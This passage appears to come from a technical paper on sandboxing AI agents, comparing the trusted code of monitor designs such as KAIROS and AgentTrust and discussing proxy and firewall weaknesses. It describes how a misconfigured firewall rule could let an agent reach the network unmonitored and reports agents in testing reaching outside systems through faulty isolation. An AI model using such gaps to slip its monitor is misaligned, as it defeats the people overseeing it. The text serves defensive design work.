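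| KAIROS | Nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it | Monitor, file layer, proxy and virtual machine software |
| Dongol's fence | Injections reveal nothing that the plan could not | Interpreter and monitor |

The planner is not in the last row because Dongol's theorem holds for every plan, including one that sends all the data to the attacker. An owner who wants to keep the data private has to trust the planner too.

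The checking software can be fairly small. AgentTrust has about 5,000 lines of core code, fewer than seL4. But it runs inside the same trust boundary as the agent program, and Yang does not try to protect it from an attacker who controls that program. Its TCB therefore also includes the agent program and the operating system.

KAIROS puts the monitor out of the agent's reach, but its prototype depends on the host's Linux kernel, which has about 31 million lines of code in recent versions. Even a monitor of 100,000 lines would add only about 0.3% to that. Hempel and colleagues assume that the monitor, the virtual machine software and the host are correct and small enough to validate. With Linux on the host, nobody can examine all of the TCB, so it is not small in Anderson's sense.

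The line count overstates how much of the host an attacker can reach. A program in an ordinary sandbox can often make requests directly to the host's kernel. In KAIROS, the agent's programs make requests to the virtual machine's own kernel instead. They can reach the host only through the virtual machine software, the file layer, the terminal connection and the proxy, so these deserve the closest examination.

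The proxy is especially exposed because it decrypts all the agent's traffic and interprets replies from websites that an attacker may control. Its designers could divide it as OpenSSH's developers divided their server, with a separate restricted process to interpret each connection. A bug in that process could still mislead the monitor about one connection, but it would not expose the others. Replacing Linux on the host with a microkernel would remove far more code from the TCB, but seL4's proofs do not cover its support for virtual machines on x86 processors.

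Correct software can still fail to isolate an agent if someone configures it wrongly. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organizations' real systems, in some cases through misconfigured isolation. The TCB therefore includes the settings that isolate an agent as well as the monitor's code.

In KAIROS, one of these settings is a firewall rule that sends all of the virtual machine's traffic to the proxy. If an administrator leaves it out, or writes it for only one of the internet's two address systems, the agent may be able to reach the network without going through the monitor. Before giving an agent access to anything valuable, the owner can have a test program inside the virtual machine try every available route to an outside computer, then check that the monitor recorded every attempt.
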